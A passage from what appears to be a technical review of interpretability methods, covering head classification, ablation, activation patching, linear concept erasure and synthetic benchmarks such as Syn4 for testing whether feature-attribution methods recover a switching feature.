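In the single-author preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) instead sorts heads into six attention patterns, including attention to the previous token, to the first token, and to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (the induction pattern). Xu calculates each head's selectivity score by dividing its attention to the *k* positions that fit the pattern by $1/(T-k)$, where *T* is the sequence length. A head needs a score of at least 30 to belong to a class, and at least 50 to count as part of the induction circuit.

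These thresholds are hard to apply to small tasks. Under the formula, a head with one target among 256 tokens scores 30 when it puts 12% of its attention on that target, but with four tokens the maximum score is 3. The paper also reports scores in the millions for some heads. The formula's maximum for one target among 256 tokens is 255, so the calculation must have used a different baseline.

Xu checks whether the heads selected for their matching pattern matter by removing them and comparing the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. In three models with about a billion active parameters, the heads above the threshold of 50 accounted for 94% to 100% of the effect on the induction task. However, those models started with accuracies of only 1% to 4.8%, so there was little performance to lose.

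The clearest result comes from a smaller model with eight layers, which learned to recall a code word given earlier in a text. In one training run, removing four selected heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect. Xu trained the model from six random starting points, and different heads were responsible for the recall each time. A head's position in the network is therefore a poor guide to its role, and a description of the heads in one trained model has to be checked again in the next model trained.

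## Interventions on features and components

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can change the feature in the input, ablate a head or layer, patch in an activation from another input, or erase a direction found with a probe. In each case, they check whether the prediction changes.

### Changing the input

The simplest test is to replace one token, keep the rest of the input fixed, and count how often the predicted class changes. Any change shows that the prediction depends on that token.

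A researcher who wrote the labelling rule knows which bit flips should change the answer. The three-bit rule (the label is *a* if *s* = 0 and *b* if *s* = 1) has only eight inputs, so the researcher can check every flip.

To change a latent rule, the researcher has to rewrite everything that reveals it, because there is no single token to flip. In the task where every answer may be too large by one, this means rewriting all five worked additions. If the rule a model follows is unknown, the researcher can also run the model on random inputs and fit a formula to its answers.

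These tests treat the model as a black box, so they don't show where it represents the feature or what it does with it.

### Ablating a head or layer

To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on a randomly chosen input. The researcher then measures the drop in accuracy or the change in the class scores. The same procedure works for an MLP or a whole layer.

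In the one-layer model for the three-bit rule, the MLP computes the score ReLU(*a* − *s*) + ReLU(*b* + *s* − 1). Suppose the model answers 1 when this score is above ½. Replacing the head's output with its average sets all three bits to ½, so the score is always 0 and accuracy falls to 50%. This shows that the model needs the head, but the head carries every feature, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of *s*.

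Averaging only the part of the head's output that depends on *s* is more informative. The score becomes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-\tfrac12)$$

This is still 0 when *a* and *b* are both 0, and 1 when both are 1, but it is ½ when they differ. If the model then answers at random on the inputs where they differ, its accuracy is 75%, the best any model can do without *s*.

### Patching the switch

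Patching replaces an activation with one that the model really produced on another input:

1. Run the model on a source input and store its activation at the chosen place.
2. Run the model on a base input, but put the stored activation in the same place.
3. Compare the new answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of such methods, calls this an interchange intervention. A researcher who wants to move one feature and leave the others alone can patch a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write this as

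$$x_{\text{patched}}=x_{\text{base}}+\big(v\cdot x_{\text{source}}-v\cdot x_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

where *v* is a vector of length 1 along that direction.

Suppose the one-layer model stores *s*, *a* and *b* along perpendicular directions at the readout position. The base input is (*s*, *a*, *b*) = (0, 1, 0), for which the correct answer is *a* = 1. If we patch the direction for *s* from any source with *s* = 1, the MLP receives the same vector as it would for (1, 1, 0). Both neurons then output 0, and the answer changes from 1 to 0. The model has switched from *a* to *b*, although the input tokens are the same.

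The same patch has a visible effect on only half of the base inputs with *s* = 0:

| Base input (*s*, *a*, *b*) | Answer before | Answer after patching in *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

A success rate over all pairs can therefore make a patch look worse or better than it is. If success means that the answer changes, a perfect patch scores only 50% on these inputs. Many researchers instead use interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines as the share of patches after which the model gives the answer expected under the hypothesis. But if the base and source are both random, they have the same *s* half the time, and *a* and *b* are equal half the time. The expected answer then differs from the original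 in only a quarter of pairs, so a patch that does nothing scores 75%.

The remedy is to use only pairs in which *a* and *b* differ within the base and *s* differs between the base and the source. On those pairs, a patch with no effect scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

### Telling the switch from the finished label

A patch that changes the answer may have moved *s* or a label that the model had already computed. If a researcher patches the whole readout vector after some layer, with (0, 1, 0) as the base, three sources are enough to distinguish the main possibilities. The table gives the answer after patching, depending on what later parts of the model use from that vector.

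| Source (*s*, *a*, *b*) | They read *s* | They read *a* | They read the label | They read none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The source (1, 1, 1) is the most useful for detecting *s*, because it has a different switch from the base but the same label and *a*. The source (0, 0, 0) has the same switch as the base and a different label, so patching *s* alone should have no effect.

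In the two-layer model for this rule, the first layer copies *s* to the readout position and the second fetches the selected bit. Patching the readout vector after the first layer gives the column for *s*, and patching it after the second gives the column for the label. This shows that the model used *s* between the two patching points.

Patching a vector that holds *s*, *a* and *b* side by side also produces the results in the column for the label, because the patch replaces all the information the MLP receives about the input. The researcher can distinguish this vector from one that holds the label by patching the direction for *s* alone, or by checking whether a linear probe for the label beats the 87.5% ceiling at that place.

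Wu and colleagues warn about the same confusion when researchers train a direction to produce a desired answer. If the training target is always the source's answer, the direction may only transmit that answer. A perfect score then supports only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns whatever answer it is given.

### Steering a small encoder-decoder

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) used ablation and patching to trace a complete mechanism, then tested it by editing activations. Their model has two encoder layers, which process the whole prompt, and two decoder layers, which produce the answer one token at a time. Each layer has eight heads. The model is small and trained from scratch, but it outputs a sequence rather than a single class.

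Each prompt assigns colours to symbols and defines functions by example. If B stands for blue and D for pink, then "B S D = pink blue pink" shows that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. The model has to apply S to other arguments. After training on 10,000 prompts, it was 94% accurate on 2,000 new ones.

The researchers used path patching to find out which earlier heads feed into which later ones. They stored all activations from a normal run, then recalculated the input to one later head with a single earlier head's contribution replaced by its average and everything else unchanged. Running the model with this altered input shows how much the earlier head matters through that one connection.

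They concluded that the model works with positions. One chain of heads marks each colour with the position of its symbol in the question. Another chain determines from the worked example which argument position comes next. A head in the last decoder layer matches this position to the marked colours and copies the corresponding colour to the output.

If this is right, swapping the positions of the two arguments in the first chain and holding the other chain fixed should make the last head attend to the wrong colour. It did, and shuffling the positions at random did not produce the same systematic shift. The swap also raised the scores of the swapped colours. Accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to other heads that do similar work, which they did not edit.

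The experiment is good evidence for what this head does, but weaker evidence that the circuit accounts for the model's behaviour. The circuit analysis also left out the MLPs, based on earlier work on a different task. The researchers found a similar circuit in a second model with three encoder and three decoder layers. But the mechanism was rigid, since moving the function symbol from the middle to the front of the expression reduced accuracy to chance.

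Linear probes for the function's identity also performed at chance throughout the model. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the model has no explicit vector for each function and instead follows the example's pattern of positions. A linear probe cannot rule out a non-linear encoding, but the edits show how the model could apply a function without encoding its identity.

### Erasing what a probe finds

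Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used probes to test whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common value. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured its accuracy at its own task.

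The researchers used BERT, which is not small. Before any erasure, it predicted words in unmasked text with about 94% accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
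| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Erasing the part of speech did far more damage than the control. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, compared with a baseline of 59% for always guessing the more common value, but erasing it did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used this information. The result for syntactic relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and the random control did almost as much damage.

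In another control, the researchers gave the erased property back to the model as an explicit input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for syntactic relations, so erasing syntactic relations must have removed other information as well.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do the erasure in one step and with much less damage. They proved that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

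$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[x])$$

Here *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* projects onto the directions that correlate with the feature, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 and still left some of the information. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. Erasure had its greatest effect at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with the older method.

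In the one-layer model for the three-bit rule, LEACE replaces *s* with ½ and leaves *a* and *b* unchanged, even if the three directions are not perpendicular. Accuracy falls to 75%, as it does when the researcher averages the part of the head's output that depends on *s*.

LEACE removes only linear information, so it can miss a feature that a model uses. For example, the model described earlier stores a single number equal to *a* when *s* = 0 and 1 − *a* when *s* = 1. This number averages ½ for either value of *a*, so LEACE changes nothing. More generally, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that for a feature with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, and none if the feature does not covary with the activations. With a switching rule, fitting a separate eraser on each branch avoids the problem.

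LEACE can also remove more than the target feature. If the readout vector encodes only the finished label, which agrees with *a* on 75% of inputs, erasing *a* also removes the label. Accuracy then drops to 50%, although the rest of the model no longer needs *a*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the activations' covariance with the task label. SPLINCE can't help here because *a* and the label share the only direction left.

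Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of several large language models. They started at the first layer, so each later eraser was fitted to activations that the earlier ones had already changed. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In the largest Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Missing grammatical information alone can't explain a loss that high, so the erasure must also have disrupted the model in other ways.

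### From probe scores to causal effects

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies the same sequence of probing and erasing on a large scale to three pretrained models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. None of them is a small transformer of the kind discussed here. The researchers tested 63 features that specialists had designed by hand, on five clinical tasks, for a total of 945 combinations of model, task and feature.

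For each combination, they found the layer where a linear probe worked best, erased the feature there and measured the model's performance on held-out data. They counted a feature as used if erasing it lowered performance reliably and by more than removing a random subspace did.

| Result | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | 648 | 68.6% |
| Encoded, with no confirmed effect | 199 | 21.1% |
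| Not encoded | 98 | 10.4% |

The 199 combinations confirm that decodable features often have no measurable effect. However, 648 is probably too high as a count of the features the models use separately, because many of the 63 features are strongly correlated and erasing one also removes parts of others. For one model that detects seizures, the criterion counted all 63 features as used. The eraser was a simplified version of LEACE without the rescaling step, which makes it more likely to remove parts of other features. The random subspace also did not always have as many dimensions as the one the eraser removed.

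The researchers also merged the most strongly correlated features, and the effects of whole feature families hardly changed. This supports their conclusions about families, such as the importance of frequency content, more than those about individual features.

Even when a whole probe direction affects behaviour, the features that contribute most to the probe's weights may not be responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations at one layer into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked the features by alignment with a probe for truth, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, where chance would give fewer than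 one.

They then subtracted 16 features at a time from the activations and counted how many answers flipped:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest by the effect of a small change | 5.4% |
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The most effective set also came from the probe, but its selection accounted for how active each feature was. Alignment with the probe's weights was a poor guide by itself because it ignores how strongly each feature fires. The 16 most aligned features shifted the probe's output more than the features high in both rankings did, but flipped fewer answers. Ranking by small changes was no better, since such changes may not predict the effect of removing a feature entirely. Removing the full probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers.

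It is less clear what the effective features represent. In one sample of 800 statements, ablating the features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). The features evidently push the model towards "True", but that doesn't show that they encode whether a particular statement is true. Subtracting a feature removes both its average effect and its variation between statements. Patching in its value from a statement with the opposite truth value would test the variation alone.

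### Activations that no input produces

Replacing a feature with its average can give the model a value that never occurs in the data. In the three-bit example, the switch *s* is always 0 or 1 but its average is ½, and training doesn't determine how an MLP should respond to ½. The hand-built MLP gives a score midway between the classes, but another MLP could follow the rule on all eight inputs and favour either class at *s* = ½. A drop in accuracy would then partly reflect an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar value.

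Taking the replacement from a real input keeps a single feature within its normal range, since the patched value of *s* is always 0 or 1. It can still create combinations of features that are absent from the training data. If a bit *c* always equals the label in training, patching *c* alone produces a mismatch, but testing whether the model relies on *c* requires that mismatch. The effect of an ablation can also differ between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

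Tiwari and colleagues checked for this kind of disruption by confirming that the edited model still answered "True" or "False" every time. They also found that ablating the features that ranked high on both lists removed 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the features most aligned with the probe, so its larger effect did not come from a larger edit. A small classifier always outputs a valid class, so the first check can't detect disruption there. A researcher can instead check whether the edited activation is farther from the nearest real activation than real activations usually are from each other.

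### Components that hide an effect

Ablating one head may change the class scores but not accuracy, because another head supplies the same information. Suppose two heads each contribute half of the signal for *s* in the three-bit model. Replacing one head's output with its average changes the value that reaches the MLP from 0 to ¼ or from 1 to ¾. When *a* and *b* differ, the score falls from 1 to ¾ if the correct answer is 1 and rises from 0 to ¼ if it is 0, but accuracy stays at 100%. Accuracy falls to 75% only when both heads are averaged.

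Tang and colleagues found that removing any one head from their model made little difference, so they used two kinds of ablation. Ablating all heads but one shows whether the remaining head is sufficient, which helps when several heads carry copies of the same information. Ablating a single head shows whether it is necessary, which helps when heads carry different information. If one head in the three-bit model carries *s* and another carries *a* and *b*, keeping only the first gives 50% accuracy and keeping only the second gives 75%, so neither is sufficient alone.

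Wu and colleagues searched the 12-layer GPT-2 small for a direction that encodes which of two names in a sentence comes first. Patches to any single head in the most important layer never succeeded. Patches to the two most important heads together succeeded less than 20% of the time, and patches to the combined output of all heads in that layer succeeded about 48% of the time.

A model can also contain true backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when another component fails. Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that, in large language models, these backups can hide the effect of patching a whole component. Holding later components at their values from the normal run prevents them from compensating, which isolates the patched component's direct effect.

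### Patches that work through a dormant path

Patching a direction can also produce an effect that the model's normal computation does not rely on. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a linear network that copies a number *x* to its output through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ transmits *x* to the output. Suppose we patch from a source with *x* = 5 into a base with *x* = 1, along the direction midway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, so it only appears to have found where the network stores *x*. Patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ together gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the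 output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. They trained single directions to encode which name came first, and used patches that should make the model give the repeated name. They measured how much each patch reduced the score gap between the two names and how often the answer flipped. They also repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

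| What they patched | Score gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP at one layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP had a sizeable effect on the scores, although patching the whole MLP did not. Most of that effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. The researchers conclude that the patch activated a dormant path.

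Wu and colleagues reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so a genuine representation may include a part along those directions. In the toy network, they removed that part from $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and calculated that the patched output would be 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ would also count as illusory by that test.

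However, the figure of 1.8 comes from using a vector shorter than 1. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, which gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. Both directions therefore pass the test, so it cannot distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the roles of the two directions.

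The dispute about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% flipped answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that the score gap can halve when the model's probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that consistently removes half the gap is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. The example with two heads for *s* supports reporting both the share of flipped answers and the change in the score gap. The groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found about 70% success in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

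For a small transformer, the most useful check is to patch the whole component as well as the direction. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole component has none, the direction's effect probably depends on a combination that the component never produces. The direction should also work on pairs not used to find it, including pairs whose source has a different switch but the same label.

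## Tests in which the relevant features are known

When researchers write the labelling rule themselves, they can count how many of the relevant features a method identifies. With a switching rule, the relevant features change from one input to the next, so a single ranking of features for the whole data set cannot be correct for every input.

### Switching data sets

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built a data set with ten numbers per input. They drew the first number, $x_1$, from one of two bell curves, centred at 3 and −3. The label depends on $x_2$ to $x_5$ when $x_1$ comes from one curve, and on $x_6$ to $x_9$ when it comes from the other. The paper is inconsistent about which curve goes with which group. Either way, five features are relevant to each input, namely the switch $x_1$ and the four features in the group it selects.

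The researchers trained a network with three dense hidden layers on this data and used six methods to rank the features of each input. One was their own method, L2X, which trains a second network to pick the features that carry the most information about the model's answer. They scored each method by the median rank of the five relevant features, which is 3 if those features take the top five places. L2X did best, but the median is also 3 if the relevant features rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 9th and 10th, so a method can get a perfect score and still rank the switch last of the five.

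Later studies mostly use three sets called Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, from the 2019 paper by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar on their method INVASE. Each input consists of eleven independent numbers, $x_1$ to $x_{11}$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. In Syn4, the label *y* follows

$$P(y=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{U}},\qquad U=\begin{cases}x_1x_2 & \text{if } x_{11}<0\\[2pt] x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4 & \text{if } x_{11}\ge 0\end{cases}$$

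In Syn4, the sign of $x_{11}$ determines which formula applies, and $x_7$ to $x_{10}$ have no effect. When $x_{11}<0$, Syn5 uses the product $x_1x_2$ and Syn6 uses the sum of squares. When $x_{11}\ge0$, both use a third formula, based on $x_7$ to $x_{10}$.

Measures that score each feature separately are of little use here, as with the three-bit rule. On its own, $x_{11}$ carries only about 0.002 bits of information about the Syn4 label, less than any of $x_3$ to $x_6$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ each carry none on their own.

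### Hits and false alarms

Let *R* be the set of features relevant to an input and *S* the set that a method names. The two standard scores are the true positive rate (TPR) and the false discovery rate (FDR):

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{|S\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad \text{FDR}=\frac{|S\setminus R|}{|S|}$$

Researchers score a method by the share of the relevant features it finds and the share of the features it names that are irrelevant. They calculate both shares for each input and then average over inputs.

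For Syn4, *R* contains $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_{11}$ when $x_{11}$ is negative, and $x_3$ to $x_6$ and $x_{11}$ otherwise. When $x_{11}$ is negative, a method that selects $x_1$ and $x_2$ but not $x_{11}$ finds two of the three relevant features. A method that always selects all seven of these features finds every relevant one, but 4/7 of its selections are irrelevant when $x_{11}$ is negative and 2/7 are irrelevant otherwise. The table gives these and other cases, with averages over both conditions.

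| Features named on Syn4 | TPR, $x_{11}<0$ | TPR, $x_{11}\ge0$ | Average TPR | Average FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the relevant ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, but without $x_{11}$ when it is negative | 67% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| The same, but without $x_{11}$ when it is positive | 100% | 80% | 90% | 0% |
| The same, but never $x_{11}$ | 67% | 80% | 73% | 0% |
| $x_3$ to $x_6$ and $x_{11}$ on every input | 33% | 100% | 67% | 40% |
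| All seven on every input | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Five of the eleven at random | 45% | 45% | 45% | 64% |

A method can thus have a true positive rate of 90% and no false discoveries while missing the switch feature on half of all inputs, so researchers should also report how often a method identifies that feature.

### TabNet's masks

Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, designed a network for tables of data that chooses features in several steps. At each step it computes a mask, a set of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and multiplies the input features by it:

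$$M_i=\mathrm{sparsemax}\big(P_{i-1}\cdot h_i(a_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the information passed from the previous step, $h_i$ is a learned function and $P_{i-1}$ lowers the weight of features that earlier steps have used. Sparsemax resembles softmax but can set weights to exactly zero. The component that computes the masks, which the paper calls an "attentive transformer", is a single fully connected layer followed by normalisation and has no self-attention, despite its name.

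On Syn4, TabNet reached an AUROC of 0.776 (standard deviation 0.017). A network given only the seven features that affect the label in at least some examples reached 0.774, and one given all eleven features reached 0.558. TabNet had evidently learned to ignore the four useless features, but its score doesn't show that it also ignored the features that the switching rule made irrelevant to each example.

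The masks give more direct evidence. Arık and Pfister show that one mask concentrates on $x_{11}$ and that features outside the two groups receive almost no weight. But they didn't calculate TPR or FDR, and the table shows that a method that never selects $x_7$ to $x_{10}$ could still have an FDR of 43%. To get sharper masks, they also trained the models for these pictures on 10 million examples, rather than the 10,000 used in the accuracy comparison.

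Several masks are also hard to read together. *InterpreTabNet* (2024) points out that there is no obvious way to reconcile attention spread across TabNet's steps, and trains successive masks to differ from one another. This makes the masks easier to read without making them more likely to be correct.

### How a method can hide the switch

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) tested how often eight methods recover the relevant features, and examined the switch separately. INVASE, L2X, REAL-x and their own method, Hide&Seek, each train a selector network that chooses features and a predictor network that receives only those features. LIME fits a linear model to predictions near one input, and SHAP averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the others. The other two methods, a random forest and a penalised linear model, each give one ranking of the features for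 the whole data set.

The table shows results for seven of the methods after training on 10,000 examples. TPR and FDR are medians of 20 runs on Syn4. The last column gives averages of single runs on Syn4 to Syn6.

| Method | TPR | FDR | Inputs on which it names $x_{11}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99% | 4% | 99.8% |
| REAL-x | 98% | 15% | 100% |
| INVASE | 90% | 4% | 54.7% |
| SHAP | 72% | 38% | 81.3% |
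| Random forest | 67% | 40% | not reported |
| LIME | 54% | 51% | 17.9% |
| L2X | 44% | 65% | 57.7% |

SHAP, LIME, L2X and the random forest had to select exactly five features per input. Only three are relevant when $x_{11}$ is negative, so their average FDR could not fall below 20%. The random forest's scores match those for selecting $x_3$ to $x_6$ and $x_{11}$ on every input, and no other fixed list of five features gives the same pair of scores. The forest therefore evidently identified the switch feature, $x_{11}$, but its single list could not change with the sign of $x_{11}$. L2X did about as well as choosing five features at random.

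INVASE misses the switch because its training lets the selector signal that $x_{11}$ is positive by leaving it out. The predictor receives zeros in place of the features that the selector leaves out, and the training objective rewards accurate predictions from few features. Suppose the selector includes $x_{11}$ only when it is negative. Because $x_{11}$ comes from a continuous distribution, it is practically never exactly zero, so the predictor can learn that a zero means $x_{11}$ was positive. The predictions stay just as accurate, and the selector uses one fewer feature on half of all inputs. Jethani and colleagues first described such leaks in 2021.

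Ellinson and colleagues prove that this arrangement beats the intended one on INVASE's objective whenever a feature's value matters only for choosing the branch. The selector can leave out the switch for every input in the most common branch, so if one branch covers 90% of the data, a method can miss the switch 90% of the time. In Syn4 to Syn6 the branches are equally common, so a method can miss it 50% of the time. Over 20 runs, INVASE found the switch at a median rate of about 51%.

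The worst case is even lower because the two branches in these sets use different features. If the selector shows $x_1$ and $x_2$ for one branch and $x_3$ to $x_6$ for the other, the predictor can use the set of visible features to identify the branch, so the selector can always omit the switch feature, $x_{11}$. This may have happened in one set of runs with slightly correlated features, in which INVASE selected $x_{11}$ on only 5.9% of inputs.

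The overall scores show the same pattern. In Syn6 five features are relevant on both sides, so omitting the switch feature on one side gives a TPR of 90%. In Syn4 and Syn5 it gives 83% or 90%, depending on the side. Ellinson and colleagues measured 90%, 83% and 90% for INVASE on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6. When they added $x_{11}$ by hand wherever INVASE had omitted it, TPR rose to at least 99.8% on all three.

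*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (Peng, Fang and Li, 2023) reprints the INVASE paper's figures of 99.8%, 84.8% and 90.1%. Two of the three already fit the pattern, but the standard scores did not show that the missing feature was the switch. The method Peng and colleagues propose reached 95.5%, 89.3% and 93.8%. It also trains both networks together and replaces hidden features with zeros, so the same leak is possible.

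More data did not solve the problem. With a million training examples, INVASE still had a TPR of 90%, 84% and 90%, while L2X improved from 44% to 83% on Syn4. REAL-x avoids the leak by first training the predictor on randomly chosen features, which prevents the selector from agreeing on a code with it. Hide&Seek trains both networks together but mixes noise into the features:

$$z_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\hat x_j$$

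Here $m_j$ is the selector's weight for feature *j*, between 0 and 1, and $\hat x_j$ is a value of that feature drawn at random from the training data. The replacement for $x_{11}$ looks like any other value of that feature but has the wrong sign half the time, so hiding $x_{11}$ makes the predictions worse.

In principle, the predictor could detect a replacement that doesn't fit the other features. With pairwise correlations of up to 0.9, however, Hide&Seek still identified the switch on more than 99% of inputs. Its other scores were less robust. Ellinson and colleagues also generated labels from real credit records, with the customer's age as the switch. With the Syn4 formula, Hide&Seek's FDR rose to 34% and its TPR fell to 87%, compared with TPRs of 58% for INVASE and 63% for REAL-x.

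### Acquiring features one at a time

In dynamic feature selection, a model starts with no features and acquires them one by one, choosing each based on the values it has already seen. On Syn4, the strategy that needs the fewest features is to acquire $x_{11}$ first and then only the features of the branch it selects, for a total of three or five. A method that always acquires the most informative single feature would instead start with one of $x_3$ to $x_6$.

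*Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2026) trains one network to generate the weights of another, so that each subset of acquired features gets its own predictor. The paper compares this method with others on three synthetic tasks from the INVASE paper. An ensemble of five such networks had F1 scores of 67% to 78%, averaged over budgets of two to ten features, compared with 52% to 68% for INVASE. These scores measure how well a method predicts the label, so they don't show whether it acquires the switch feature.

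Another of their tasks, Synergistic Pairs, is closer to finding a switch, because no single feature carries any information about the label. The ensemble scored 71% on it. Two greedy methods, which acquire the most informative feature at each step, scored 53% and 65%, so greedy selection didn't always fail.

### What these tests can say about transformers

None of these results comes from a small transformer classifying the feature values. Chen and colleagues explained a dense network, and TabNet's masks come from fully connected layers. Ellinson and colleagues used dense networks for the selectors and predictors in their comparison, and applied SHAP to an ensemble of decision trees. The dynamic method contains a transformer component, but its only input is a marker for each feature showing whether the model has acquired it. Its attention therefore can't depend directly on the sign of $x_{11}$.

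The data sets and scores are easy to apply to transformers, because TPR and FDR require only a list of features for each input. A researcher could train a small transformer on Syn4, with one token per number, and use attention maps, gradients or interventions to make these lists.

Attention maps can also leave out the switch, much as INVASE does. In the two-layer model for the three-bit rule (the label is *a* if *s* = 0 and *b* if *s* = 1), the second layer attends only to the selected bit. Someone who read only that layer would always identify the selected bit but never *s*, for a TPR of 50% and an FDR of zero.

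### The data's rule and the model's rule

The main objection to all these tests is that they compare a method's answer with the rule behind the data, while the method is supposed to describe the model, which may not follow that rule. Chen and colleagues thought their network's error rate made it safe to assume that the network had learned the important features and ignored the rest.

An error rate is weak evidence of which features a model uses, as Syn4 shows. Syn4's labels are partly random, so even a perfect model is right only about 63% of the time when $x_{11}<0$ and 82% when $x_{11}\ge0$, or 73% overall. A model that ignored $x_1$, $x_2$ and the switch, and applied the sum of squares to every input, would be right 50% and 82% of the time, or 66% overall. That is only seven points below the maximum.

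A method that described this model perfectly would select $x_3$ to $x_6$ on every input. Its TPR against the data's rule would be 40% and its FDR 50%, about as bad as LIME's scores. A method that analyzed only the data could score much better.

INVASE-style methods learn to select features and predict labels at the same time, so they are closer to tools for analysing data than to methods for explaining an existing model. L2X is meant for existing models, but *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that its interpretation in terms of information holds only if the model's probabilities match the true ones and L2X's second network predicts correctly from every subset of features. In the comparison by Ellinson and colleagues, SHAP explained a tree ensemble and LIME explained a separate neural network, so part of the difference in their scores may come from the models.

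A researcher can narrow the gap by testing the model before testing the method. For a model trained on Syn4, useful checks include:

- **Accuracy on each side of the switch.** The figures should be close to 63% and 82%. A model that always uses the sum of squares fails on the negative side, just as one that always answers *a* fails the three-bit rule where *s* = 1.
- **Inputs where the branches disagree.** On half of all inputs, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3^2+x_4^2+x_5^2+x_6^2-4$ have opposite signs, so the likelier label depends on $x_{11}$. Reversing the sign of $x_{11}$ should change the model's answer on these inputs and on no others.
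- **Changes that should have no effect.** The answer should stay the same if $x_{11}$ changes without crossing zero, or if the features of the inactive branch take new values.

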